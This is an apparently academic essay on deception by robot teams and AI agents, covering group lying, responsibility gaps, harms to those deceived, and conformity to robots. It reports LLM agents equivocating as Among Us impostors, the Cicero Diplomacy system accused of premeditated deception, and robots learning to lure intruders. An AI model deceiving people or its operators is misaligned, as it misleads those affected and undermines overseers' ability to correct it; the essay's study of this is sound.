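The decoy at the east gate is part of a plan that it does not represent internally. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that a human helper can be in a partly similar position. An employee who lies for a boss need not share the boss's wish to deceive. The employee shows loyalty by lying, even if nobody believes the lie. Sorensen thinks the idea that liars must intend to deceive seems plausible only because philosophers concentrate on cases with one speaker, one listener and one statement.

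Like the employee, the decoy has no stake in whether the guards believe anything. But the employee understands that the statement is false, and so can refuse to make it or share the blame for making it. The decoy has no such understanding and cannot refuse, so its role in the deception is closer to that of the lamps it carries.

Sorensen also points out that people sometimes tell a lie they want the listener to catch, because it helps another lie succeed. This tactic suits robot teams well. One robot could broadcast a position so clumsily faked that an opponent spots the fake at once. Having seen through one trick, the opponent may then trust a subtler false signal from another robot. Considered alone, the first robot has failed to deceive anyone about its position, although it has done exactly what the team needed.

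Marsili mentions three roles that the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished in speech. The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal answers for them. A company's spokesperson is the animator and sometimes the author, and the company is the principal. A robot that plays a recorded message is only an animator, while one that composes its messages with a language model is also an author. In either case, the principal is whoever put the robot there to speak for them. The roles also fit the decoy, which says nothing but performs a movement that its operator chose and should answer for.

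When the people involved lack information, a group can deceive others without any member intending to. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes a journalist asking a company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is still safe if someone crushes the pill. She has the authority to answer but has not seen the confidential tests, so she gives her best guess at what the company believes and says the drug is safe. Most of the board believe the opposite, but they hear about her answer only after the company has deceived the public.

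Whether this is a group lie on Lackey's definition depends on what it takes for a group to intend something, which Lackey mostly leaves open. Michael Bratman's account requires each member to have the intention, and Margaret Gilbert's requires the members to have openly committed themselves to it together. The opioid company meets neither condition. It might meet the condition of a functionalist account, on which a group has an intention if some state of the whole organisation functions as an intention does, turning its goals and information into action. But Hyska argues that Lackey cannot easily accept this. Lackey lets a spokesperson assert things that the members do not believe, on the ground that people can authorise someone else to speak for them, but people cannot authorise someone else to intend for them.

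Hyska then adds a scheming executive, who kept the spokesperson and the board uninformed so that no one could accuse the company of intending to deceive. If group intention requires the members to have intentions about the statement, the company escapes that accusation. A firm could divide up the work on a decoy in the same way. One contractor would program what looked like an ordinary patrol route, and another would fit lamps, supposedly for safety. If group deception were defined only by a shared intention, the firm would benefit from making sure its contractors never had one.

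### Deception that no one ordered

In the warehouse case, not even an executive planned the deception. Robotics has few clear examples of this kind. Ghiya and Sycara's agents worked out for themselves how to deceive, but they received a reward for doing so. Closer evidence comes from language models that had a role and a goal but no instructions about what to say.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which most players are crewmates with tasks to finish and a few are impostors who try to kill them without getting caught. Llama 3.2, a language model Meta released in 2024, played every part. The games had four to eight players, in 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with 100 games of each. When a player reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors talked for three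 rounds and then voted on whom to eject. The prompts gave each player its role, its objective and the rules.

Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements by type. It classed 91.2 per cent as equivocation, meaning vague or hedged talk that misleads but is technically true. Falsehoods made up 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent, and Gemini could not classify the rest. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (*r* = 0.56), but no type of deception reliably predicted who won. Impostors won more often than crewmates, especially when there were several impostors. The rules probably explain much of this, since impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates. Three impostors among eight players need only two kills, while a single impostor among seven players needs five.

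The figure for equivocation probably includes some ordinary vagueness. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 statements, but they also made equivocation the most common type of deception among crewmates, who had no role to hide. Llama 3.2 is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may deceive differently.

Still, nobody wrote the impostors' evasions for them. A player whose goal is to kill the others and avoid detection can hardly be candid, so whoever assigns that role has in effect asked for deception. This is harder to say of the warehouse engineers, whose robots could have earned the same reward by patrolling better.

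Suppose the warehouse robots also learned to broadcast that the goods were in the shed. Marsili's definition of group lying looks well suited to machines here, because it does not require an intention to deceive. To show why it should not, Marsili gives a variation on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Everyone knows that the directors commissioned the cheating device, but a loophole protects them from conviction as long as the company denies that they knew. The company therefore denies it, without hoping to convince anyone, and Marsili counts this as a lie. (There is some experimental evidence against this view, since people are readier to call a false explanation a lie when the speaker means to deceive.)

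According to Marsili, a group lies when it asserts something it considers more likely to be false than true, even if it isn't certain. It can also lie about its intentions, for example by promising to refuse a donor's money while planning to take it if offered. But a company that declares its chemicals safe without having checked is bullshitting rather than lying, because it leans toward neither believing nor disbelieving the claim.

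The warehouse robots might meet this condition. Some computer scientists treat an AI system as accepting a claim if it acts as though it were certain of it, and these robots race back to the warehouse whenever an intruder approaches, as though the goods were there. But the robots fall short of assertion because they cannot give reasons when someone challenges their broadcast, and they have no reputation to lose. Their owner could make a commitment through them, as a company does through a spokesperson, but only by giving them the authority to speak for it on the matter. Marsili removes one obstacle to saying that machines lie by dropping the intention to deceive, but assertion still requires a commitment, which is another obstacle.

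Sincerity about plans is no easier to judge. Cicero is an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* discusses a survey in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors accused Cicero of "premeditated deception" over a commitment to another player. Another interpretation is that Cicero changes its mind but does not deceive. Under Marsili's definition, a promise that was sincere when made is not a lie, so whether Cicero lied depends on which interpretation is right. In a team, one robot may make a promise while another plans the next move, and then it is unclear whose change of mind matters.

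Hormio sets two conditions for an honest group statement, neither of which depends on what the speaker believes or intends. The statement must not conflict with the group's earlier statements or with what its relevant experts know, unless there is a coherent reason for the change. And if the group claims expertise, it must have formed its position in good faith on the best evidence available to it. In 2019 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, which contradicted years of reports by the agency's scientists. Hormio concludes that the agency itself lied, even if its head was sincere, because what it said did not match what it knew.

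Suppose the warehouse company's test engineers told its managers that the robots had learned to lure intruders to the shed. If the company kept assuring customers that its robots never mislead anyone, then on Hormio's account it would be lying, even if the sales staff believed what they said. Before the tests, the same assurance would not have conflicted with anything the company knew. But a company that avoided testing its robots because it feared what it might find could not claim to have formed its position in good faith.

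### Companies and robot teams

Hormio limits the account to highly organised groups that can form beliefs of their own, such as companies, governments and universities. The company that makes the robots qualifies, but the robot team usually does not. Its members do not deliberate about what the team's position should be, and none of them can ignore another's expert report in bad faith. If the fence team's log lists three robots while its broadcasts suggest twelve, the mismatch resembles the one Hormio describes, but the team has no official position for the log to contradict.

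*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) offers a test for group agency that does not require human members. An agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings accordingly. A group is an agent in its own right if we have to treat it as one to make sense of what it does. Coordination alone is not enough, and List still regards the individuals as the agents when workers strike or villagers cooperate on a public good.

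A shill team probably fails this test, because each robot follows simple rules about what is near it, and those rules already explain what the team does. Fang and colleagues' planner comes closer to passing. When fully coordinated, it picks one plan for the whole team, so the natural explanation of any single move is that the team is pretending to head for the false goal. Yet this team is in another way less of a group than the shills are, because a central planner with five robots is much like a single deceiver with five bodies, and it is clearer where its deception is located.

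### The responsibility gap

Showing that a team deceives does not settle who should answer for it. Some philosophers worry that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps, where something bad happens and nobody is responsible. Applied to a deceiving team, the argument is this:

1. A person is fully responsible for a deception only if they knew, or could reasonably have known, that it would happen, and had enough control to prevent it.
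2. In a robot team, the knowledge and the control are divided among designers, suppliers, operators and the machines.
3. It can therefore happen that no person has enough of both.
4. The machines cannot make up the difference, because they cannot bear responsibility.
5. A robot team can therefore deceive someone without anybody being fully responsible.

The fence team could come about through individually harmless decisions. One supplier writes the rule that robots report each other, to prevent collisions. Another puts the reports on an open radio channel because encryption would drain the batteries. The operator then buys three robots for a short fence, where they meet constantly. Nobody has all the facts needed to predict the miscount.

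Responsibility gaps can arise without advanced AI. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the gap arising from new AI systems reduces to two older problems: collective agency and "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If that is right, such gaps are not new, though robot teams may make them more common.

Dividing a decision may also change how people behave. Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty of Groups*, put 1,677 people into 447 groups of two to five. Each group watched a die roll over a video call and had ten minutes to agree on a number to report. Each member then received half the reported number in pounds, except that a six paid nothing, so any group that had not rolled a five could gain by claiming one. Among the groups that could gain and reached agreement, 16 per cent of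 pairs lied, compared with 27 per cent of groups of three, 36 per cent of groups of four and 38 per cent of groups of five.

This is surprising, because every member had a veto. If each member had independently had a 0.4 probability of agreeing to lie, 16 per cent of pairs would have lied (0.4²), but only 1 per cent of groups of five (0.4⁵). Muehlheusser and colleagues note that the rise fits research on guilt sharing, in which people feel less to blame for a decision that any of the others could have blocked. But they did not measure guilt, and lying may also have been easier to justify in larger groups because it paid more people. They also cite an experiment by Castillo and colleagues in which the lie harmed a charity and groups of three behaved no differently from individuals.

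Robots have no guilt to share, so these results apply only to the people who run them. If a designer, a supplier, a lawyer and an operator must all approve a team of shills, each extra signature may make the others more willing to sign, even though it looks like a safeguard. The charity experiment hints that this effect could be weaker when the people signing have a sympathetic victim in mind.

### Who could answer for a team

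The most direct reply to the gap argument is that somebody chose to deploy the whole team. The fence operator may not have controlled the reporting rule or the radio channel, but could have kept the robots off the fence. People who release a system without understanding its combined behaviour are responsible for taking that risk, much as someone who mixes unlabelled chemicals is responsible for the fumes. This undermines the inference that nobody had enough control because control was divided. But taking a risk is a lesser wrong than deceiving someone. If the operator could not have foreseen the miscount, the people it misled can complain of carelessness at most.

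How much an operator could have foreseen depends partly on how hard they tried. The fence operator could have asked an outsider to listen for an hour and say how many robots there were. The warehouse engineers could have checked where the simulated intruders went and what drew them there. Milkowski and Weninger's games, and the robots that evolved false signals about food in Floreano and colleagues' experiments, also make it harder for anyone who gives agents competing goals to claim that deception surprised them. A duty to foresee therefore narrows the gap to deceptions that reasonable testing would have missed.

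Military law already holds some people responsible for acts they neither ordered nor carried out. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. However, the doctrine requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot lacks the state of mind that such crimes usually require. It also requires effective control, which an operator lacks if they can neither inspect a team's software nor stop the team during a mission. By analogy, responsibility for a deceiving team should fall on whoever has access to its test results and the power to halt it.

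Christian List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that an organised group that qualifies as a moral agent can bear responsibility that does not reduce to its members' responsibility, and that recognising this may close some gaps. In the later paper, List extends the idea to AI and argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are engineered to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else, or both. A moral agent needs more than goals and the means to pursue them, so a team that was merely very good at deceiving intruders would not qualify.

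Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that demanding moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva also argues that transferring liability fills a gap only by applying independently justified norms of group responsibility. For example, a contract could make the radio supplier pay for everything the fence team does, but whether the supplier deserves the blame would still depend on what it did and could have known.

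Treating the robot team itself as responsible could also help its owners avoid blame, because they could shift it to the team. Hyska retells two of Lackey's examples of companies choosing who should take the blame. Volkswagen blamed its emissions fraud on "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame.

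Taylor (2022), in Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, set out to assess the claim that groups of people can be responsible for what AI does even when no individual can. Taylor concluded in the published paper that collective responsibility is of limited use, because either the existing models of it do not apply or the responsibility they provide does not remove the problems of having nobody responsible. One of those problems may be that people whom a robot team has deceived get no explanation. An insurer could compensate a driver whom a fake crowd of robots had sent the wrong way, but it could not explain why the robots did it or promise that they would stop.

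## What deception does to those deceived

A driver who loses an afternoon to a fake crowd of robots is harmed, and so is anyone who is injured or makes a bad decision because of a deception. The driver may also object that the trick itself was wrong, whether or not anyone lost anything by it, because the team used people for its own purposes or tampered with their judgement about where to go. People are often harmed without being wronged, as when robots damaged by lightning block a road. It is harder to say whether a deception can wrong someone without harming them.

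Suppose a courier company sends a dozen delivery robots down a side street to draw traffic off the main road, so that its own van can get through. A driver on the way home sees the robots turn off, concludes that something is blocking the road ahead, and follows them. The main road is clear, but the side street is just as quick, and the driver never learns about the trick.

### Wrong without harm

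Kantians would probably say that the company wronged the driver. They regard coercion and deception as the two basic ways to wrong someone, because both violate a person's autonomy, the power to decide for oneself what to do. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people who are tricked into contributing to an end never had the chance to choose whether to contribute. The driver helped to clear the road for the van without choosing to. On one version of the view, the trick was wrong because the driver could not have consented to it, since someone who knows enough to consent is no longer fooled.

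This explains the complaint without requiring a loss, but it suits luring better than deterring. A patrol that makes ten robots look like sixteen only needs the intruder to give up, not to contribute anything, so the wrong would have to lie in controlling the intruder's choice. A fake crowd also doesn't exactly bypass anyone's judgement, since the driver reasoned sensibly, though from evidence that the company had staged.

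The consent test also seems to condemn too much, since it rules out any action that works only by deception, even misleading a burglar about the number of guards. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil rejects the test, partly because Kant allowed some actions it forbids. On Pallikkathayil's interpretation, many of our moral duties depend on political philosophy, and even on the decisions a society has actually made. In the driver's case, we would therefore ask what the rules of the road entitle people to expect. If the law forbids fake diversion signs, a fake stream of traffic may violate the same entitlement, even if nobody arrives late. But robot crowds are new, and if a society hasn't decided what people may expect of them, this account may give no definite answer.

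Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, would say that the driver may have been harmed. They hold that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of their desires, and that most people want to avoid false beliefs, both for its own sake and to avoid trouble. On this view, a harm has the form "Mary desires that *p*, and *p* is not the case". If the driver wanted not to be mistaken about the road, having the false belief was a harm of this kind.

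Deception can frustrate what the driver wants even if the driver never finds out. Fehige and Wessels compare this to breaking a promise to a dying woman that her novel will appear after her death. The broken promise frustrates her desire because she wanted the novel to appear, not merely to believe that it would.

On this account, whether deceived people have a complaint depends on what they want, and Fehige and Wessels accept this. They discuss an advertisement that said, truthfully, that hospitals recommend acetaminophen, the pain reliever in Anacin-3, more than any other. Readers tended to conclude, wrongly, that hospitals prescribed Anacin-3 most. They then imagine a version in which the advertiser only wants to spread the word about a useful drug, the readers are not curious about it, and the false belief never affects a decision. They argue that the advertisement in this version does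 no harm and is therefore not wrong.

A driver who didn't mind being steered and didn't care why the robots turned off would have no complaint either. Fehige and Wessels suspect that anyone who demands more respect for truth than this is making an idol of it. But a Kantian can reply that the objection to the courier company is about who gets to decide, not about truth. The two accounts disagree only about the few people who don't mind being steered.

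In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher explains why some deceptions are especially bad. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale under a contract, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve a shared history and duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant. Danaher's main example is a companion robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Even if nobody watches the recording, the owner has reason to see the companionship differently.

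The driver has no such relation with passing delivery robots, so there is nothing to betray. Danaher thinks other moral considerations more easily override what the parties owe each other when their relation is thin. Betrayal is therefore an additional wrong in some cases, but it does not explain why deceiving strangers is wrong.

The courier company might say in its defence that it told no lies. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all thought lying worse than other kinds of deception, and many philosophers still do. Cohen and Zultan tested some of the assumptions behind this view in *The Deceiving Game*. In their experiment, a consultant saw three balls from an urn and advised an investor, who would profit only if the urn held mostly blue balls. The consultant earned more when the investor invested more, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

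Each consultant had only one way to mislead. Some could falsely say they had seen two blue balls. Others could say "I saw blue", which was always true because every draw included at least one blue ball. The rest could place a small bet on the blue urn, knowing the investor would find out about the bet, much as a shill does in the three-shell game.

In a classroom experiment with economics students, those who had to lie were no less willing to deceive than the others. Investors responded about as strongly to a bet as to a statement. Cohen and Zultan argue that if lying were worse because it breaks a special trust, we would expect people to trust statements more and be more reluctant to lie, though they do not claim that behaviour settles what is right. The stakes were small and the players were classmates, but the result gives the courier company little reason to think that deceiving by movement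 is more innocent than lying.

### Opponents, bystanders and people in care

A burglar watching a fence has a weaker complaint than the driver. On an account like Pallikkathayil's, the burglar presumably has no right to an accurate count of the guards. Fehige and Wessels' theory gives the burglar's desires the same weight as anyone else's, but the owners' desire to keep their property can outweigh them. Some opponents, such as athletes, may even have agreed to tricks. These points don't justify every harm to an opponent. If robots lure a burglar into a shed and he falls through its rotten floor, they have helped to cause the fall.

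Bystanders have not agreed to be deceived, and their beliefs may be irrelevant to the team's goal. Suppose the robots outside the stadium are trying to draw away one security guard. Dozens of other people will see the same rush and may think there is an emergency, and some could get hurt in the crush. The operator does not intend to deceive these people but can easily foresee that they may be misled.

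The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin has proposed a definition of deception that covers such cases. As Fehige and Wessels report it, people deceive if they lead someone to a false belief, either intentionally or by failing to take due care over what that person comes to believe. An operator who ignored the crowd would deceive it through negligence. Fehige and Wessels doubt that care is due when it would make no difference to anyone's welfare. Near a stadium, care could make a great deal of difference to people's welfare, since the operator could wait until fewer people were around.

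People in a robot's care depend on it and may be less able to check what it does. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) starts from the person deceived rather than the deceiver. A robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, for example when its appearance leads people to overestimate what it can do. Sharkey and Sharkey consider this wrong when it harms individuals or society. That standard covers deception caused by a designer's carelessness as well as deliberate deception, but it would not count a betrayal as wrong if it harmed no one.

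Danaher's account covers harmless betrayals and extends naturally to teams. For example, one robot might keep an elderly man company while another cleans his flat. The companion relays his words to the cleaner, which sends them to his insurer. Both robots do their jobs, so he could watch either for weeks without noticing anything wrong.

Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters. Here the companion's friendly signals serve the insurer. The manufacturer could not excuse this by claiming that the robot's loyalty belongs to its maker. In Danaher's view, the robot's thick relation is with the user, with whom it shares a history, and companies that sell robots as companions take on the duties of that role. Whether carers may deceive someone for that person's own good is a separate question.

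Deceiving the team's own operators is different in kind from deceiving anyone else, because it undermines the people who are supposed to correct the team and answer for its actions.

### Animals and machines

Robots have already acted as something like shills among cockroaches. In 2007, José Halloy and colleagues described in *Science* putting small wheeled robots into groups of cockroaches. The robots looked nothing like insects, but they carried paper coated with the chemicals cockroaches use to recognise one another, and the cockroaches accepted them.

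The arena had two shelters, each large enough for the whole group. Cockroaches prefer the dark, but they also stay longer where others are resting, so a group tends to gather in one place. When one shelter was darker, groups of sixteen cockroaches chose it in 73 per cent of trials and the lighter one in 27 per cent. Halloy and colleagues then replaced four of the sixteen with robots programmed to prefer the lighter shelter, and the mixed groups chose that shelter in 61 per cent of trials.

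In the other trials the cockroaches prevailed, and the robots joined them in the dark because they also responded to company. The shills in Pettinati and colleagues' simulations had a similar weakness when their attraction to the flock was too strong.

On Artiga and Paternotte's functional account, the scent was deceptive because its designers put it there to make robots pass for cockroaches. The lighter shelter probably did the insects no harm in a laboratory, though a pest controller could use the same method to lead them to poison. It is harder to see how the robots could have wronged the cockroaches. A cockroach does not choose its ends in the Kantian sense or share a history with the robots. It may want to be in the dark, but it probably has no desire to avoid being mistaken. Any objection to deceiving a cockroach therefore concerns what happens to it afterwards. The case of a dog that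 has lived with a household robot for years is less clear, because the dog may have something closer to a thick relation with the robot.

It is doubtful that a machine can even be harmed. All the accounts of wrongdoing discussed here require someone who can make choices, want things or be loyal. If only something with a mind can be wronged, and the marks in Pettinati and colleagues' simulations have no minds, then giving them a misleading count does not wrong them.

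The usual objection to deceiving robots is that people rely on them. If a hospital's delivery robot follows a fake crowd into the wrong wing and a patient's medicine arrives an hour late, whoever staged the crowd is to blame for the harm to the patient. This does not show that anyone wronged the robot, and the objection does not apply when nobody depends on the machine, so fooling simulated targets in a laboratory wrongs no one.

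The reply also changes what kind of wrong is involved. If the patient was asleep throughout and formed no false belief about the crowd, the team did not deceive the patient. It still wronged the patient by interfering with something the patient was entitled to rely on, much as a thief does by picking a lock. If a nurse reads the robot's report and wrongly concludes that there was an emergency in the other wing, the team has deceived the nurse through the robot.

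Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" could be used to challenge the claim that machines have no minds that matter. It holds that behaviour is our best evidence of what others feel or intend, so if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it has a feeling, we should treat the feeling as real. Danaher uses this view to argue that robots can be genuine friends. Danaher does not argue that people can wrong robots by deceiving them, but the view could be extended to support that claim.

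The simulated marks would not qualify under Danaher's test, because they do little except follow a crowd. A language-model agent that complained about being tricked would be a harder case. One complaint would be weak evidence, because the agent could have learned it from people's many written complaints about deception. The test would also require the agent's other behaviour to be consistent with the complaint.

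Fehige and Wessels sketch an argument that someone who holds a false belief also desires not to hold it, and the argument could be stretched to cover machines. On their account, a belief is an inner state that normally occurs only when what it represents is there, and a desire is a tendency. Someone who mistakenly believes there is a frog in front of them still has a tendency to picture frogs only when there are frogs. They therefore have a tendency, and so a desire, not to hold this false belief.

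A robot's frog detector has much the same tendency. But Fehige and Wessels apply the idea that tendencies are desires only to human beings, and they suspect that at least one step in the argument fails anyway. Without that restriction, the idea would imply that a bathroom scale desires not to be wrong about people's weight.

### What a group adds

When people doubt a witness, they usually look for another, and a deceiving team can supply that one too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a street is dangerous, and that a stranger is three times as likely to run from a dangerous street as from a safe one. Seeing one person run should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. Seeing three run, each for their own reasons, should raise it to 75 per cent. But if one operator sent all three, they provide no more evidence than a single runner, and none at all if the operator would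 have sent them whether or not the street was dangerous.

This matters only if people treat robots as separate voices. Psychologists have tested whether they do with versions of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which a volunteer says which of three lines matches another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. According to *The power of social influence*, Asch's volunteers gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of the rounds in which the actors did, and the average in 44 close replications was 25 per cent.

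Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the human actors used in earlier conformity experiments with three Nao robots, 58-centimetre humanoids with different voices and eye colours. The robots all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. Sixty adults took the test, twenty alone, twenty with three human actors and twenty with the robots. The human actors made the adults significantly less accurate, and 83 per cent of the adults' errors matched the actors' answer. The robots had no detectable effect, but with only twenty adults in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

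Children responded differently. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse than those alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, so the robots were not simply distracting them. In those rounds, 74 per cent of their errors matched the robots' answer. The study did not compare the robots with a group of human children, and Vollmer and colleagues note that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. Such deference would still matter outside the study, since most robots that children meet will belong to some adult or company.

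Adults may resist robots only when the right answer is obvious. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), 30 adults played a game with three small, snowman-shaped robots. In each of 20 rounds, the players picked which of six pictures best fitted a word such as "irony", and could then change their minds. In six rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible picture, which was never the person's first choice. Half of the participants saw how many players had picked each picture before they gave their final answer. They switched to the robots' choice in 29 per cent of those six rounds, compared with 6 per cent for participants who could not see the robots' first answers.

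When asked why they had changed their answers, 69 per cent of those who saw the robots' choices said that the robots seemed cleverer or that a majority is usually right. None mentioned pressure, though their ratings on another question suggested they had felt some. Such explanations should be treated with caution, because in *Who will you imitate?*, a school study with a Nao robot, children said they had copied the robot more than the videos showed. The adults' trust was also fragile. Those who had switched and then learned that the robots were wrong switched again in the next such round 29 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who had switched and been right.

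The game is also an example of deception with little or no harm. Salomons and colleagues arranged the six rounds so that the robots' choice was correct in three and the participant's first choice was correct in the other three. Someone who always followed the robots would have scored the same on those rounds as someone who never did. But the three robots agreed because they were programmed to, and participants who took their agreement for three separate judgements were mistaken about what they were relying on.

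Later experiments complicate the finding that adults resist plain errors. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, ran a similar game with 63 people and concluded that robots can influence people both by seeming to know better and by peer pressure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that robots are more likely to be outnumbered by people than to surround one person, and concluded that even a robot in the minority can create pressure to conform.

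A robot that can argue may not need a group to mislead people. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 secondary school students work on a geometry problem with a single robot that defended a wrong solution. All the students had already produced evidence for the right one. Three accepted the robot's solution at once, eleven more accepted it after a debate, and eight held out. The experiment did not include a comparison with several robots, so it does not show whether a second robot would have persuaded the remaining eight.

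A group's power to make people conform seems to depend heavily on unanimity. Vollmer and colleagues report that in Asch's research, conformity fell sharply if even one member gave a different answer. A single honest robot might therefore protect a person from being deceived by the others, but whoever controls the whole team can make sure that none of the robots is honest.

A team can also use the people it deceives to deceive others. When a man outside a stadium runs after a shill, he helps convince the people behind him to run too. Unlike the shill, he is sincere, so he will give an honest but wrong answer to anyone who stops him to ask what is happening.

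## Weighing the team's gain against the harm

Deception can do good as well as harm, and Arkin has described this conflict without settling it. In a 2018 editorial for Technology and Society, he asked whether people have a fundamental right not to be lied to or deceived by robots. In an earlier version, he called this a "deontological" right, meaning one that does not depend on the results of respecting it. Arkin writes that Kant's ethics would support such a right because it treats lying as fundamentally wrong.

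Arkin counters that deception may also do good, even outside war and sport. A rescue robot might deceive a panicking person to calm them, or a care robot might use a falsehood to manage a patient with dementia, and either could help keep the person alive. Arkin adds that the intention in such cases is good even on a rights-based approach. But a kind motive does not cancel a right. Reading a friend's letters without permission violates their privacy, even when done out of concern.

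Arkin declines to say whether robotic deception is justifiable and presents the piece as a way to start a discussion. He asks whether a good purpose is enough to justify giving a robot the ability to deceive, and how to ensure that people use that ability only where its designers intended.

### The consequentialist test

Consequentialists judge actions by their results alone. For any course of action *a* open to a team's operators, let

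*V*(*a*) = *B*(*a*) − *H*(*a*) − *T*(*a*)

where *B* is the expected benefit to the team and everyone else, *H* is the expected harm to marks and bystanders, and *T* is the expected cost of lost trust. A deception *d* passes the test only if *V*(*d*) is greater than *V*(*h*), where *h* is the best honest alternative.

"Expected" means that each outcome is weighted by its probability, so the sum has to include the chance that the trick fails or someone exposes it. A loss to the mark counts as much as an equal gain to the team, whereas in Wagner and Arkin's algorithm the mark's loss is a reason to deceive.

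The comparison with honest alternatives is easy to forget. A courier company that sends a fake stream of robots down a side street might do more good than harm if its van is carrying blood to a hospital. The deception would still fail the test if a sign asking drivers to take the side street would have worked as well.

The same formula applies to Arkin's question about abilities. A company deciding whether to build robots that can deceive should add up the benefits and harms of every likely use, including uses it would never approve. The product may therefore fail the test even if using deception in a rescue would pass.

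### One patrol, two purposes

A patrol that includes scarecrow robots, which cannot detect anyone, shows how the test works. The figures are invented. Four working robots and four scarecrows guard a store of scarce medicines. The true chance of capture is 0.3, but a thief who believes all eight robots work expects it to be 0.6. Ten thieves consider breaking in each year. Six would try if they thought the chance of capture was 0.3, but only two would try at 0.6.

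| Patrol | Thieves who try | True chance of capture | Thieves who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working robots | 6 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Four working robots, four scarecrows | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Eight working robots | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Adding the scarecrows prevents an average of 2.8 thefts a year. If each theft would have left five patients untreated, the deception lets 14 more patients a year get their medicine. The thieves lose what they would have stolen, but fewer of them end up in custody, because the patrol catches an average of 0.6 a year instead of 1.8.

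That comparison favours the scarecrows, but the right comparison is with honest alternatives. Eight working robots would be honest and would prevent another 0.6 thefts, enough to treat three more patients. The scarecrows pass the test only if the money they save would do more good than that, perhaps by paying for more medicine. They would also have to do more good than other honest measures, such as a stronger door.

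Suppose the same eight robots guard a border that people need to cross to escape a massacre, and turn back anyone they catch. Ten families reach the border each year, and they respond to risk exactly as the thieves did. With only the four working robots, 4.2 families would get across each year. Adding the scarecrows reduces that to 1.4.

The operator's gain is the same as before, because four dummies still reduce the number of people or families who get past by 2.8. But each one who doesn't get past is now a family left in danger. A family that stays because it expects a 40 per cent chance of getting through has given up an actual chance of 70 per cent.

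Arkin observes that the benefits to a deceiving team are clearly apparent, but this is true of both patrols, so it cannot justify either. A team's gain has no moral weight until someone has shown that the team's purpose is worth achieving.

The border patrol is wrong partly because of whom it stops, but the deception matters too. Eight working robots would deceive nobody and would still let only 0.8 families through, so the best honest alternative at this border is to open the gate rather than buy more robots. The scarecrows do harm of their own by deterring four families who would otherwise have tried to cross, 2.8 of whom would have succeeded. Deception also makes a bad purpose cheaper to pursue, which matters if cost was the only thing holding the operator back.

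### Deceiving people for their own good

In both versions of the patrol, the team gains at the expense of the people it fools. Other-oriented deception is easier to defend because it is meant to benefit the person deceived. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (TED_HRI Workshop, 2026), which announces a meeting at the robotics conference RO-MAN, describes an effort to design deceptive behaviour that is ethically acceptable and respects the autonomy of older people, patients and children.

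The measured benefits are modest so far. In a 2016 experiment by Shim and Arkin, included in a review by Esposito and colleagues, 34 people with an average age of 69 did a task that combined movement and thinking. A robot responded with a gesture of happy surprise even when they had given several wrong answers. The participants found the task less taxing but did not perform better.

People who care for patients with dementia have faced the same choice for much longer. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking proposed by Dresser, which starts with distraction and going along with what the patient already believes. Outright lies come last and are acceptable only to protect the patient from physical or psychological harm. In one example, a woman became upset whenever her husband said goodbye, so he began telling her that he was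 going shopping. Carers have also persuaded patients to get dressed by telling them that their family would arrive soon. That lie is harder to defend under this ranking, because a carer could probably find another way to persuade them.

The main objection is that such deception is paternalistic, because somebody else has decided for the patient that comfort matters more than the truth. Wang and colleagues report that judgements about what deception is acceptable in dementia care come mostly from carers and researchers. Few studies have asked the patients, and those have relied mainly on what the patients recalled afterwards.

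It matters who decides, because carers and patients may want different things. Staff and managers in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* cared more about how the robots affected residents' wellbeing than about whether residents mistook them for real animals. But one doctor in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* felt using robots meant somehow deceiving people, and others thought dignity was at risk.

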